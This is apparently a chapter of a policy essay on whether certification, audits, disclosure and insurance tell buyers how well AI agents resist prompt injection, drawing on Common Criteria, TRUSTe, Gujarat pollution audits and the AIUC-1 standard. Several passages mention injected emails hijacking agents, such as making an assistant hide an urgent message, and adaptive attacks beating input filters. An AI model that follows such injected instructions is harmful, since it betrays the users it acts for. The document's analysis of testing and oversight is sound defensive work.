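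In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), Bruce Schneier criticized companies' practice of offering prizes to anyone who could break their encryption. He argued that the rules were often unfair to attackers, that nobody controlled who took part or how carefully they worked, and that the prizes rarely paid for an expert's time. A product that survives such a contest may have attracted no serious attempt.

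His objection is strongest against a vendor that offers one small prize and advertises the result. An open offer to pay for every successful attack is still better evidence, especially if outsiders judge the claims. Irarrázaval was testing his own assistant and not selling the model, so he had less reason to arrange a flattering result. But buyers learn more from even a well-designed contest when someone wins, because one success proves that an attack exists.

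### Whether disclosure speeds up fixes

Publishing flaws might still help buyers by making vendors fix them sooner. The best-known evidence comes from ordinary software. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora and colleagues used records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, and the website SecurityFocus. They found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If that chance stayed constant, disclosure would cut an average wait of ten weeks to about four. Vendors also fixed more severe flaws faster.

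The study was observational, so flaws that became public may have differed from the others in ways that also affected how quickly vendors fixed them. But the explanation is plausible, since disclosure attracts attackers and leads customers to complain.

The Copilot cases fit this finding loosely. Aim chose to wait until Microsoft had fully fixed EchoLeak, which took months. Måløy set a deadline, and Microsoft asked him to move it to 15 July, then released its second fix on 14 July. The timing suggests that the deadline mattered, although Microsoft may have planned the model upgrade anyway. The fix failed the next day. Pressure can make a vendor release a fix sooner, but Arora and colleagues studied flaws that programmers knew how to fix, and nobody yet knows how to fix prompt injection as a class.

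## Certification paid for by the seller: Common Criteria, privacy seals and pollution audits

Companies using Copilot learned about its flaws after buying it. Certification could warn buyers earlier, because an outside expert examines a product before they choose it. But the seller usually picks and pays the expert, so an expert who fails many products may lose customers. Security certificates for IT products and privacy seals for websites have suffered from this conflict of interest. In a trial of pollution audits in India, researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors, and false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

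### Why sellers prefer lenient certifiers

Suppose two laboratories each charge $200,000 to examine a product. The strict one fails 40% of products and the lenient one fails 5%. A vendor unsure of its product expects a certificate to bring in $1 million. On average, it gains $400,000 from the strict laboratory (60% of $1 million, minus the fee) and $750,000 from the lenient one. A vendor with an excellent product would pass at either, so it picks the faster one. If buyers cannot tell the two certificates apart, the strict laboratory has to relax its standards or lose most of its work.

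Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, describes a model of this choice by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole. In most cases, sellers seek approval from a single certifier and resist pressure to improve the product. Competition between certifiers raises standards only in special circumstances, such as when the certifiers care more about users than the sellers do.

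### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, and more than 30 countries recognise its certificates. A protection profile lists the security requirements for a class of products, such as firewalls. A security target sets out what the vendor claims about one product, and the laboratory tests only those claims. An evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, shows how rigorously the laboratory examined them. Functional testing is enough for EAL1, while EAL7 also requires a formally verified design. A product can therefore earn a high level even if the vendor's claims about it are modest.

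Under the Orange Book, the American predecessor to the Common Criteria, the National Security Agency evaluated products for government use from 1985 to 2000 at taxpayers' expense. Sellers could not choose their examiners, who worked for the buyer, but evaluations often took two or three years, so approved products were out of date. European governments let vendors hire commercial laboratories instead, and the Common Criteria adopted that approach for all but the highest levels. Evaluations still take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's review of how evaluations fail.

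### How vendors narrow the test

A vendor can make an evaluation easier by excluding difficult parts of the product. Anderson and Fuloria write in *Certification and Evaluation* that Microsoft's Windows NT earned a certificate as a workstation without a disk, a setup few customers would have wanted. A security target can also leave a task such as checking passwords to another system, which the laboratory then assumes will work. Patel notes that each exclusion may be reasonable, but that enough of them leave little to evaluate.

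Anderson and Fuloria give another example from a similar American scheme for encryption equipment. The IBM 4758, a device that stores secret keys, was the first to reach the scheme's top level. Researchers then extracted keys by attacking its software. The certificate covered only the hardware, which most of IBM's customers had not known. An AI agent vendor could likewise get an email assistant certified with its access to shared files turned off, and most customers would then turn that access on.

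The wording can mislead buyers too. British banks used card terminals they called "Common Criteria Evaluated". Under the requirements, tampering with one should have cost a criminal at least $25,000, but researchers defeated a terminal with a paperclip pushed through a small hole in its case. GCHQ, the British agency that regulated the evaluation laboratories, said it was not responsible because the terminals had been "evaluated" but never "certified". The banks' trade association kept the laboratory's name secret, so nobody could hold the laboratory to account.

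### Certified products that needed patches

Microsoft's Windows Server 2003 Service Pack 2 received a certificate at EAL4+ in February 2008. EAL4 is the highest level that commercial products commonly reach, and the plus sign means the product also met some requirements from higher levels. According to Anderson and Fuloria, people later found several vulnerabilities in the certified product.

This does not show that the laboratory did a poor job, because the certificate was never a guarantee that the software had no flaws. The patches caused a different problem, because a certificate covers one exact version. Customers who install a patch no longer have the certified product, and those who don't are left with a known vulnerability. Certification bodies can extend a certificate to cover small updates, but Patel says they work more slowly than vendors issue patches. The same problem would arise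 whenever the vendor of an AI agent changed its model.

Higher assurance levels do not guarantee that a laboratory will find unknown flaws. In *sec-certs*, an automated analysis of certification documents, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) point to ROCA, a flaw that exposed private encryption keys in products certified at high levels. Many other products get a much less demanding search, in which the laboratory looks up publicly known weaknesses and tests whether any apply, assuming an attacker with limited time and standard equipment. This is closer to running a static attack set than to making an adaptive attack.

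Buyers still seem to learn something from certification. Janovsky and colleagues matched certified products with a public database of vulnerabilities and found that some security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe flaws. The requirements may have reduced the flaws, or more careful vendors may have chosen products and certification levels that included them.

### Shopping for a laboratory

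Anderson says vendors looked for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish soonest. A government could in theory withdraw the licence of a laboratory that cut corners, but he says none ever did. He describes German evaluations as almost impossibly difficult and Spanish and Hungarian ones as easy. A German evaluation costs perhaps three times as much as a Hungarian one, although both countries' certificates are supposed to count equally everywhere.

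Governments had their own reasons to tolerate this. In the late 1990s, France made proposals for digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel, and Britain and Germany objected that the proposals were insecure. The French wrote a protection profile that suited their industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. Britain could not challenge the result without casting doubt on its own laboratories, and it let the proposal through.

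Anderson knows the system well, but his evidence consists of cases and inside knowledge, without measurements of how often different laboratories fail the same product. Some people who worked on evaluations have a better opinion of them. *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007) reports that Smith, an academic who had worked on evaluations for the vendor Secure Computing, said such schemes do produce more secure products. Patel's account makes this plausible. For example, an evaluator may find that a device supports only nine of the twelve encryption options its vendor claims. Even a fairly lenient laboratory would probably catch some such errors, so certification can improve products even if the choice of laboratory weakens it.

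### Collaborative profiles

Collaborative protection profiles, which began to appear in 2015, were meant to stop vendors from using the standard against one another. Companies in an industry write one profile for each class of product, with help from governments and academics. The American scheme also dropped assurance levels and now requires every product in a class to meet exactly the same profile.

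A common profile makes it harder for a vendor to leave an awkward feature out of the evaluation, and prescribed tests give a lenient laboratory less freedom. But nobody can prescribe the steps for finding an unknown flaw, so that search still depends on the evaluator's skill and time, and the vendor still chooses the evaluator. For AI agents, the search for new attacks is the most valuable part of the test, so a common profile would solve less of the problem than it does for firewalls.

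The companies that help write a profile also have an interest in keeping it easy to meet. Anderson thinks vendors have completely captured the system outside Europe. He cites fax machines that needed no encryption to be certified and only had to behave as fax machines should. Britain helped promote the new profiles, but by 2017 its government had decided the Common Criteria were neither necessary nor sufficient for security. It stopped licensing laboratories and approving certificates in 2019.

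### TRUSTe's certified websites

Researchers can measure the effect of weak certification more directly for websites, because they can test many of them. TRUSTe was the best-known American seller of privacy seals, which websites displayed to reassure visitors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared TRUSTe's members with other sites among roughly half a million of the most popular websites.

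Edelman judged the sites with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software browsed sites as an ordinary user would. The software entered a different email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
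|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one. Edelman found that 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. The difference remained when he allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which could fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways.

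Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. Suppose a seal costs $5,000 a year and a famous shop gains only $2,000 from it, because customers already trust the shop. An unknown site that sells its visitors' email addresses gains $20,000, because few people would register without reassurance. If both can pass the check, only the unknown site has a reason to buy the seal. Microsoft and eBay did display TRUSTe's seal, which probably made it more useful to unknown sites.

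TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices and on user complaints. Edelman found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to change anything in response.

The quality of its membership also seems to have declined. None of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had no test results from the earlier years, so he assumed sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. The early members were mostly respectable companies, and their reputations may have helped sell seals to less respectable ones.

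BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, checked its applicants more thoroughly. Its lower figure depends on only three bad sites, so it is weak evidence that the checks worked. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for BBBOnLine was in the opposite direction, although neither result was statistically significant. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. Its less demanding reliability seal had about 50,000 members. This difference fits the theory that strict certifiers struggle to attract business, though the slow approvals may also have deterred sites.

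### TRUSTe's reply and settlement

TRUSTe (2006) responded to an early version of the study by defending its checks as rigorous. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every site that earned one had to change something first.

A 12% failure rate is compatible with Edelman's result. If 12% of applicants failed and the other 88% were the 924 certified sites, then 1,050 sites applied and 126 failed. If all 126 were untrustworthy, they and the 50 untrustworthy sites that were certified made up 17% of applicants, almost seven times the share among sites without the seal. TRUSTe could have rejected most of the untrustworthy applicants and still certified too many, because so many applied.

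TRUSTe had a stronger objection to using SiteAdvisor as a measure of privacy. Its rules did not limit how many emails a member could send or what software it could offer, so a site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman answers that users treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct. His study therefore shows that the seal was a poor guide to conduct users cared about, but not that members broke TRUSTe's rules. TRUSTe also said that one of his four named examples had appeared on its customer list by mistake. Two others had left the programme, and the fourth was still a member.

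In November 2014 TRUSTe settled a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC (2015) alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recheck its members every year but failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and that it had misrepresented itself as a non-profit organisation. TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, said that the missed checks were less than 10% of the total and that most of the members concerned were reviewed every other year (Privacy Laws & Business, *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC*, 2014).

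TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, which is less than $200 for each missed check. Edelman had reported that members paid up to $7,999 a year for the seal. The order also banned further misrepresentations and required more detailed reports on TRUSTe's work on children's privacy. The settlement shows that buyers could not rely on the seal to mean that someone had recently checked the site. It does not confirm Edelman's finding, because it concerned skipped reviews, mostly in later years.

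### The pollution audit experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories that could cause serious pollution to submit an audit every year. Factories chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a reformed system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system for two years.

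Plants that stayed in the old system paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently never took the measurements. The auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59% did. The auditors reported readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, at 73% of plants, while the engineers found readings in that range at 19%. Inspectors in Los Angeles produced a similar cluster of restaurant scores at the lowest mark that earned an A.

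The reform had four parts:

| Change | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | Plants had to use the auditor that the researchers assigned |
| Central payment | Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool in the first year |
| Repeat checks | Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning |
| Accuracy pay, second year only | Auditors received 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings matched the repeat checks |

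Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings varied between plants. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

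A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, which makes the size of the fall less certain. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11. They had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had a history of violations, but a similar reform elsewhere might have a smaller effect.

### Which changes deserve the credit

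Plants were randomly assigned to the two systems, so there is good evidence that the reforms as a whole caused auditors to report more honestly. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations at plants in the reformed system, so the reform did not simply attract better auditors. Higher income alone doesn't explain the difference, since the extra money would have helped a firm do better work at all its plants.

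The experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the reformed system got the same package. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately. They also argue that each part needed the others. An auditor whom the plant can replace has a reason to be lenient even if someone checks the work. Random assignment without a fair fee would leave auditors with too little money to take the measurements. Without repeat checks, auditors could keep a higher fee and do no more work than before.

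Only accuracy pay has some evidence of its own, because it started a year after the other parts of the reform. The pollution that auditors reported had been falling at plants in the reformed system, but it rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants in the old system when the new pay began. The timing suggests that the pay made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so another change that year could have contributed.

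### Rules for auditing AI agents

The first rule for independent tests of AI agents would be that the vendor doesn't choose the tester. A public body could instead assign testers at random from a qualified list. Vendors could still pay, but into a common pool, and the fee would have to cover the cost of an adaptive attack. Testers should also apply the same scope to every agent of the same kind, using the settings that customers normally use. Buyers would learn more from a certificate for AI agents, such as AIUC-1, if it followed these rules.

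Repeat checks are harder to arrange for agents than for factories. Two competent engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, but two skilled attackers may find different weaknesses. If a second team breaks an agent that the first team passed, the first team may have been careless or unlucky. Testers' pay should therefore depend on their record over many agents, with a bonus for each new attack that others can reproduce. According to Anderson, NASA similarly paid contractors for every bug they found in software for crewed spaceflight.

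The penalty for careless work would need to be large. Suppose a laboratory saves $50,000 by skipping the adaptive attack, and a second team repeats one test in five. If the second team always exposed the omission when it repeated a test, the penalty would have to exceed $250,000 to make skipping the attack unprofitable on average. If it exposed the omission only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed $500,000. Losing future assignments could cost a laboratory that much, but only if the public body was willing to remove it from the list. According to Anderson, Common Criteria regulators never removed a laboratory from theirs.

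Even an accurate report on a weak agent would put pressure on its vendor only if customers, insurers or regulators acted on it. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity.

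## Certifying and insuring agents: AIUC-1 and the public schemes

AIUC-1 is a private certification standard for AI agents published by a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC also tests agents by attacking them, issues the certificates and arranges insurance for agents that pass. Certifiers paid by sellers tend to be lenient, but AIUC argues that an insurer has reason to be strict because it loses money if it passes a weak agent. The argument is good, but AIUC reportedly leaves most of the losses to another company, which would weaken its incentive to be strict. Buyers also cannot see what score an agent needs to pass. Governments have started their own schemes, but none yet gives buyers a test result on prompt injection.

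### Who wrote AIUC-1

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early employee of Anthropic, and Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, is among the investors. These ties give AIUC useful expertise, but they also connect it to a company whose models run many of the agents AIUC might certify. In September 2026, *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reported that AIUC had raised $40 million.

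The law firm Orrick, MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, helped develop the standard, according to Schellman, an audit firm. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) adds that Microsoft, Cisco and ElevenLabs, which all sell AI products, gave technical advice. The July 2026 version, which AIUC attached to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a filing to an international body of financial regulators, has 51 requirements in six areas:

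| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit an agent's access to data |
| Security | 10 | Test resistance to hostile inputs |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs and plan for failures |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks |

The requirements break down into 130 controls, 65 mandatory and 65 optional, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*. Which ones apply depends on what the agent can do.

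### What it requires on prompt injection

The main requirement on prompt injection, B001, is a programme of adversarial testing by a third party. AIUC recommends testing at least every quarter, keeping secure records of the results, and setting a named person and deadline for each fix. The text sets no pass mark, so an agent that fails against 1% of injections and one that fails against 10% could both meet the requirement as written, provided that someone tested them and dealt with the findings.

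Other requirements oblige vendors to monitor for injected instructions and filter inputs before they reach the model. Nasr and colleagues showed that adaptive attackers easily beat such filters, so a vendor could install one, satisfy an auditor and still have a vulnerable agent.

The requirements on tools are more promising. Vendors must restrict the agent to approved services, check the details of each tool call before it runs, and cap the number and size of transactions. These are structural controls if software outside the model enforces them. However, AIUC says only that vendors "may" use two of the strongest protections, which are running the agent's code in a sandbox and asking a person to approve sensitive actions.

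One requirement, B003, works against buyers. It requires vendors to control the release of technical details that could help attackers, and AIUC's examples of such details include performance metrics. Publishing an attack success rate helps attackers much less than publishing the text of successful attacks, which there is a case for keeping secret. But a vendor that counts its attack success rate among these metrics can cite AIUC-1 as a reason not to publish it.

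### How an agent gets a certificate

The vendor applies, pays and chooses an auditor from those AIUC has accredited. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), written by an employee of Schellman, the first accredited auditor, describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards and helps to close them. It then tests the agent by attacking it, and the auditor reviews the evidence. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says auditors examine production code, settings and logs.

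AIUC makes the final decision and issues the certificate, which lasts 12 months. It repeats the technical tests every quarter, while the auditor returns once a year. Mindgard found no list price. It also found no published procedure for an agent that fails a quarterly test, so a buyer cannot tell whether or when such an agent would lose its certificate.

This arrangement is better than the Common Criteria in one respect. AIUC runs the attacks itself, so vendors cannot look for a lenient attacker, though they can still look for a lenient auditor. But AIUC also helps the vendor prepare before testing the agent, and it may be reluctant to conclude that an agent it helped fix still isn't good enough.

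It is also unclear how hard the attackers try. AIUC models its scenarios on real incidents and updates them every quarter. Mindgard describes a library of more than 5,000 scenarios, many of them variants of the same attack, and attempts by human red-teamers. If most of the tests rerun attacks from that library, the attack set is static, and a good result would be much weaker evidence of robustness than the number of tests suggests.

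### What the certificate covers

A certificate applies to one system or product, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, the entry for a certified sales-coaching tool. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. He advises buyers to find out exactly what the audit included and to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test.

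AIUC likewise told the financial regulators that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a bank has set up an agent securely, and it recommended a fresh assessment after any important change, such as a new model. AIUC-1 itself requires internal testing before certain changes, but a vendor that replaced its model just after a quarterly test could sell the new version for almost three months before AIUC tested it.

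### ElevenLabs and its 5,835 tests

ElevenLabs sells voice agents that handle customer support, sales calls and appointments. In February 2026 it became the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. It announced that its agents had gone through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, "confirming their robustness for enterprise deployment".

| What ElevenLabs published | What it left out |
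|---|---|
| 5,835 tests | How many the agents failed |
| 14 risk categories | The number of tests and the results in each |
| Scenarios that included prompt injection | How many did, and whether the attackers adapted |
| Cover from "leading insurers" | The insurers' names, the price, the limits and the exclusions |

The missing test results do exist. Limebear, who works for ElevenLabs, writes that the process produces pass and fail rates for each category and that the vendor receives an audit report with a full breakdown. ElevenLabs can decide who sees the report. A large customer might get a copy under a confidentiality agreement, but a small one will probably see only the badge.

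Readers can learn very little from the number of tests without knowing how many the agent failed. The 14 categories average 417 tests each. If prompt injection had 417 independent tests and every attack failed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.7%. If 42 attacks worked, the observed rate would be about 10%. The announcement is compatible with either result, because outsiders don't know the pass mark.

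ElevenLabs has over three million agents on its platform, and its customers set them up for very different jobs. An agent that can look up accounts and issue refunds can do much more damage than one that only answers questions about opening hours. ElevenLabs says that an agent on its platform starts up to 75% of the way towards its own certificate, so the company's certificate may not cover everything a customer builds there. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, got its agent certified in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests. Since AIUC does most of the work, these figures don't show how thorough the tests were.

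The policy itself does cover agents that customers deploy, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. But insurance for an agent may not cover every way it can fail. According to TBPN Digest's (2026) summary of an interview with Kvist, companies buy cover for the three to five risks that worry them most. ElevenLabs gives the example of an agent that tells a customer something false, but does not say in its announcement whether the insurer would also pay if an attacker hijacked the agent.

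### The case for an insurer as certifier

Kvist argues that standards and insurance belong together, and past examples support him. American insurers helped create laboratories that tested electrical appliances because they paid for fire damage, and they fund the IIHS crash tests for a similar reason.

Suppose a company charges $100,000 to certify an agent and $200,000 a year to insure it. A robust agent causes average losses of $100,000 a year, and a weak one causes $500,000. A laboratory that only certifies agents can pass the weak one, keep its $100,000 fee and pay for none of the damage. A company that both certifies and insures the weak agent takes in $300,000 in the first year but pays out $500,000 on average, so it would do better to fail the agent than to lose $200,000.

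Insurance premiums could also help buyers compare agents. If an insurer charged $50,000 to cover one agent and $200,000 to cover another for the same job, with the same limits and exclusions, buyers would know which agent it considered riskier. Unlike the writer of a system card, the insurer would lose money if it underestimated the risk. Goldman reports that AIUC intends prices to reflect how safe an agent is. But buyers can compare prices only if they are public, and ElevenLabs has not published what it pays.

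### Who bears the loss

The argument depends on AIUC losing money when a certified agent causes harm. Mindgard, citing media reports, says AIUC designs and sells the policies for a commission but is not a licensed insurer, and that a partner insurer pays the claims. Reports have named Beazley as one partner. AIUC may also receive a bonus when claims are low. These details are uncertain because the contracts are not public and Mindgard, which sells security testing, has an interest in how people judge AIUC.

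They matter a great deal. In the example above, the insurer takes $200,000 in premiums for the weak agent and expects to pay out $500,000, an expected loss of $300,000. Suppose AIUC kept the $100,000 certification fee, earned a 15% commission of $30,000, and bore a tenth of the insurer's loss, also $30,000. It would then gain $100,000 by passing the weak agent. Failing the agent would be the better choice for AIUC only if it bore more than 43% of the loss.

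AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt the company directly. This argument is more convincing over several years than over one, because an insurer that kept losing money on AIUC's recommendations would presumably stop working with it, and AIUC's investors are counting on many years of premiums. The danger is greatest early on, when AIUC needs customers and few claims have come in.

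Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. He also cites Zack Korman, a security researcher who sees a conflict of interest at every step, because AIUC profits from the standard, the tests, the certificate and the policy. The comparison to credit ratings is a little unfair, since AIUC seems to share in some losses on agents, while the rating agencies did not share in losses on the bonds. But it shows that a lenient certifier can profit for a long time before the losses occur.

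Even an insurer that paid every claim in full would have no financial reason to worry about attacks that nobody notices. For instance, a user whose hijacked assistant hides an urgent email will probably never file a claim. The insurer's incentive to be strict is therefore strongest for visible losses, such as a fraudulent payment.

### Thin data and shared models

Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, and there are hardly any for agents. An insurer that covered 100 agents for a year without a claim could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of such agents cause a claim each year. At $10 million per claim, the right price could be anywhere from almost nothing to $300,000 per agent per year. The record would also go out of date quickly, because vendors change their models and attackers find new methods.

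Without loss records, the insurer has to rely on the tests, and the vendor knows more about its agent than the tests show. A vendor that can choose which three to five risks to insure will pick the ones it has most reason to fear, so an insurer that prices them for an average vendor will lose money.

Correlated claims are a bigger danger. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim each year. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or $10 million. If the claims are independent, it will receive more than 20 in fewer than one year out of 500, so $20 million is a comfortable reserve. Now suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and any attack that works on one works on all. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now loses $1 billion at once about once a century, which would bankrupt it if it held only $20 million.

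Real agents fall between these extremes, because many share a model but differ in their tools and software, which can stop an attack from working on all of them. AIUC advised the regulators to track how many institutions use the same model or platform, and warned that relying on a few certifiers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". If AIUC-1 became the usual certificate for agents, any gap in AIUC's tests would affect the testing of nearly every agent.

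### Insurers exclude AI from ordinary policies

Most companies that use agents have no AI-specific insurance and may assume that their existing policies would pay. Many policies do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Others explicitly exclude it. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has written a generative AI exclusion that was already in thousands of general liability policies by September 2026 (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*).

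General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and property damage, so that exclusion may matter little to a company whose agent leaks customer records. It would usually claim on its cyber or professional liability policy instead. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies, and that most policyholders have not checked for them.

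Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence on AI risks, says insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it (Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). She has a commercial interest in this claim, but the trade press broadly agrees. One exception is the insurer CFC, which has been adding explicit AI cover to its policies since June, most recently to its intellectual property insurance, according to Recamara (2026), in *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*.

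Insurers avoid risks they cannot price as well as risks they know to be bad, and they have little information about agents, so the exclusions do not show that agents are insecure. This lends some support to Grigg's view of the security market. The exclusions may make deployers more careful, since a company that has to pay for its own losses has more reason to keep an agent away from its payroll. They also help AIUC, because companies that lose their ordinary cover need to find it elsewhere.

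### What the public schemes check

A public scheme would not have to please vendors to survive. Several exist or are in development, but they were mostly designed for other products or other risks.

| Scheme | Position in December 2026 | Test of prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Standards Initiative (NIST) | Develops standards and research | Research only, no certificate |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Sets a security duty for high-risk systems; technical standards late | Resistance required, but no common test |
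| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of exploited flaws since September 2026 | No |
| Singapore's cybersecurity label | Covers smart devices | No |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Meant for smart devices | No |
| White House Accord | Outside auditors due by 31 December | Not specified; focus on internal controls |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Probably process only |

NIST's initiative, announced in February 2026, encourages companies to agree on standards for agents, supports open protocols for connecting them, and studies their security and identity. NIST has the skill to test agents, as its attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed. But it does not publish grades that buyers can look up, and vendors do not need its approval to sell an agent.

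### Europe's two laws

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to resist prompt injection. Synack's *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline* summarises it as requiring high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. An email that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions fits that description well, although Article 15 does not name prompt injection.

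The duty has three weaknesses as a source of information for buyers. First, it applies only to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, so it would not normally cover an email assistant or coding agent. Second, vendors assess their own compliance for most high-risk uses. Third, the European standards bodies were supposed to finish the technical standards in 2025 but fell behind, which led the European Commission to propose postponing the rules for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Without a standard, two vendors can both claim an "appropriate" level of security after running different tests.

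Europe has a separate technical standard for AI security, ETSI EN 304 223. HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* explains that it covers a system from design to retirement and contains mandatory requirements. A company that claims to follow the standard must meet these requirements, but they don't create a legal duty to follow it. The standard encourages security testing, but a buyer would still need to see the results.

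The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices in general. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a flaw to the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it, and provide more detail within 72 hours. They also have to tell affected users. These rules could mean that users hear sooner about flaws like EchoLeak.

The reporting duty would probably not have applied to EchoLeak, because it covers only flaws that attackers are using, and Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak against its customers. An attack that leaves no trace would not lead to a report either. The law also excludes many hosted services. It covers a remote service if a product needs it to work, so it probably includes a coding agent that customers install, along with the servers behind it, but not an agent that people use only through a website.

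From December 2027, the same law will require manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Taken literally, this requirement would be difficult to meet for any agent that reads untrusted text, because prompt injection is a known attack that nobody can fully prevent. Vendors will presumably argue that it is a general limitation of language models and not a vulnerability in their product. The regulators' response could affect agent security more than the reporting rules do.

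### Labels and auditors

Singapore has awarded security labels to consumer devices such as routers and cameras since 2020. The label has four levels, from the lowest, which requires basics such as unique passwords and software updates, to the highest, where a laboratory tries to break into the device. This is a good model for a public grade because buyers can see how thoroughly someone tested the product. But the label is for devices, and a smart speaker could earn one without anyone checking whether its assistant obeys instructions hidden in an email.

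The American equivalent is the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for wireless consumer devices that the Federal Communications Commission created in 2024, with a code that buyers could scan for details. UL Solutions, the company chosen to run the programme, withdrew in December 2025. Even if the programme had been fully working, it would not have covered an agent sold as software.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, is aimed at AI companies themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors a month before they know what those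 auditors must check. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, the same arrangement that produced many false reports in Gujarat.

An audit of internal controls could establish that a company tests its agents for prompt injection, that someone reads the results, and that managers can delay a release. This would be useful, but a company with all these controls can still sell an agent that fails a third of its tests. Buyers would learn about the failures only if the auditor published them.

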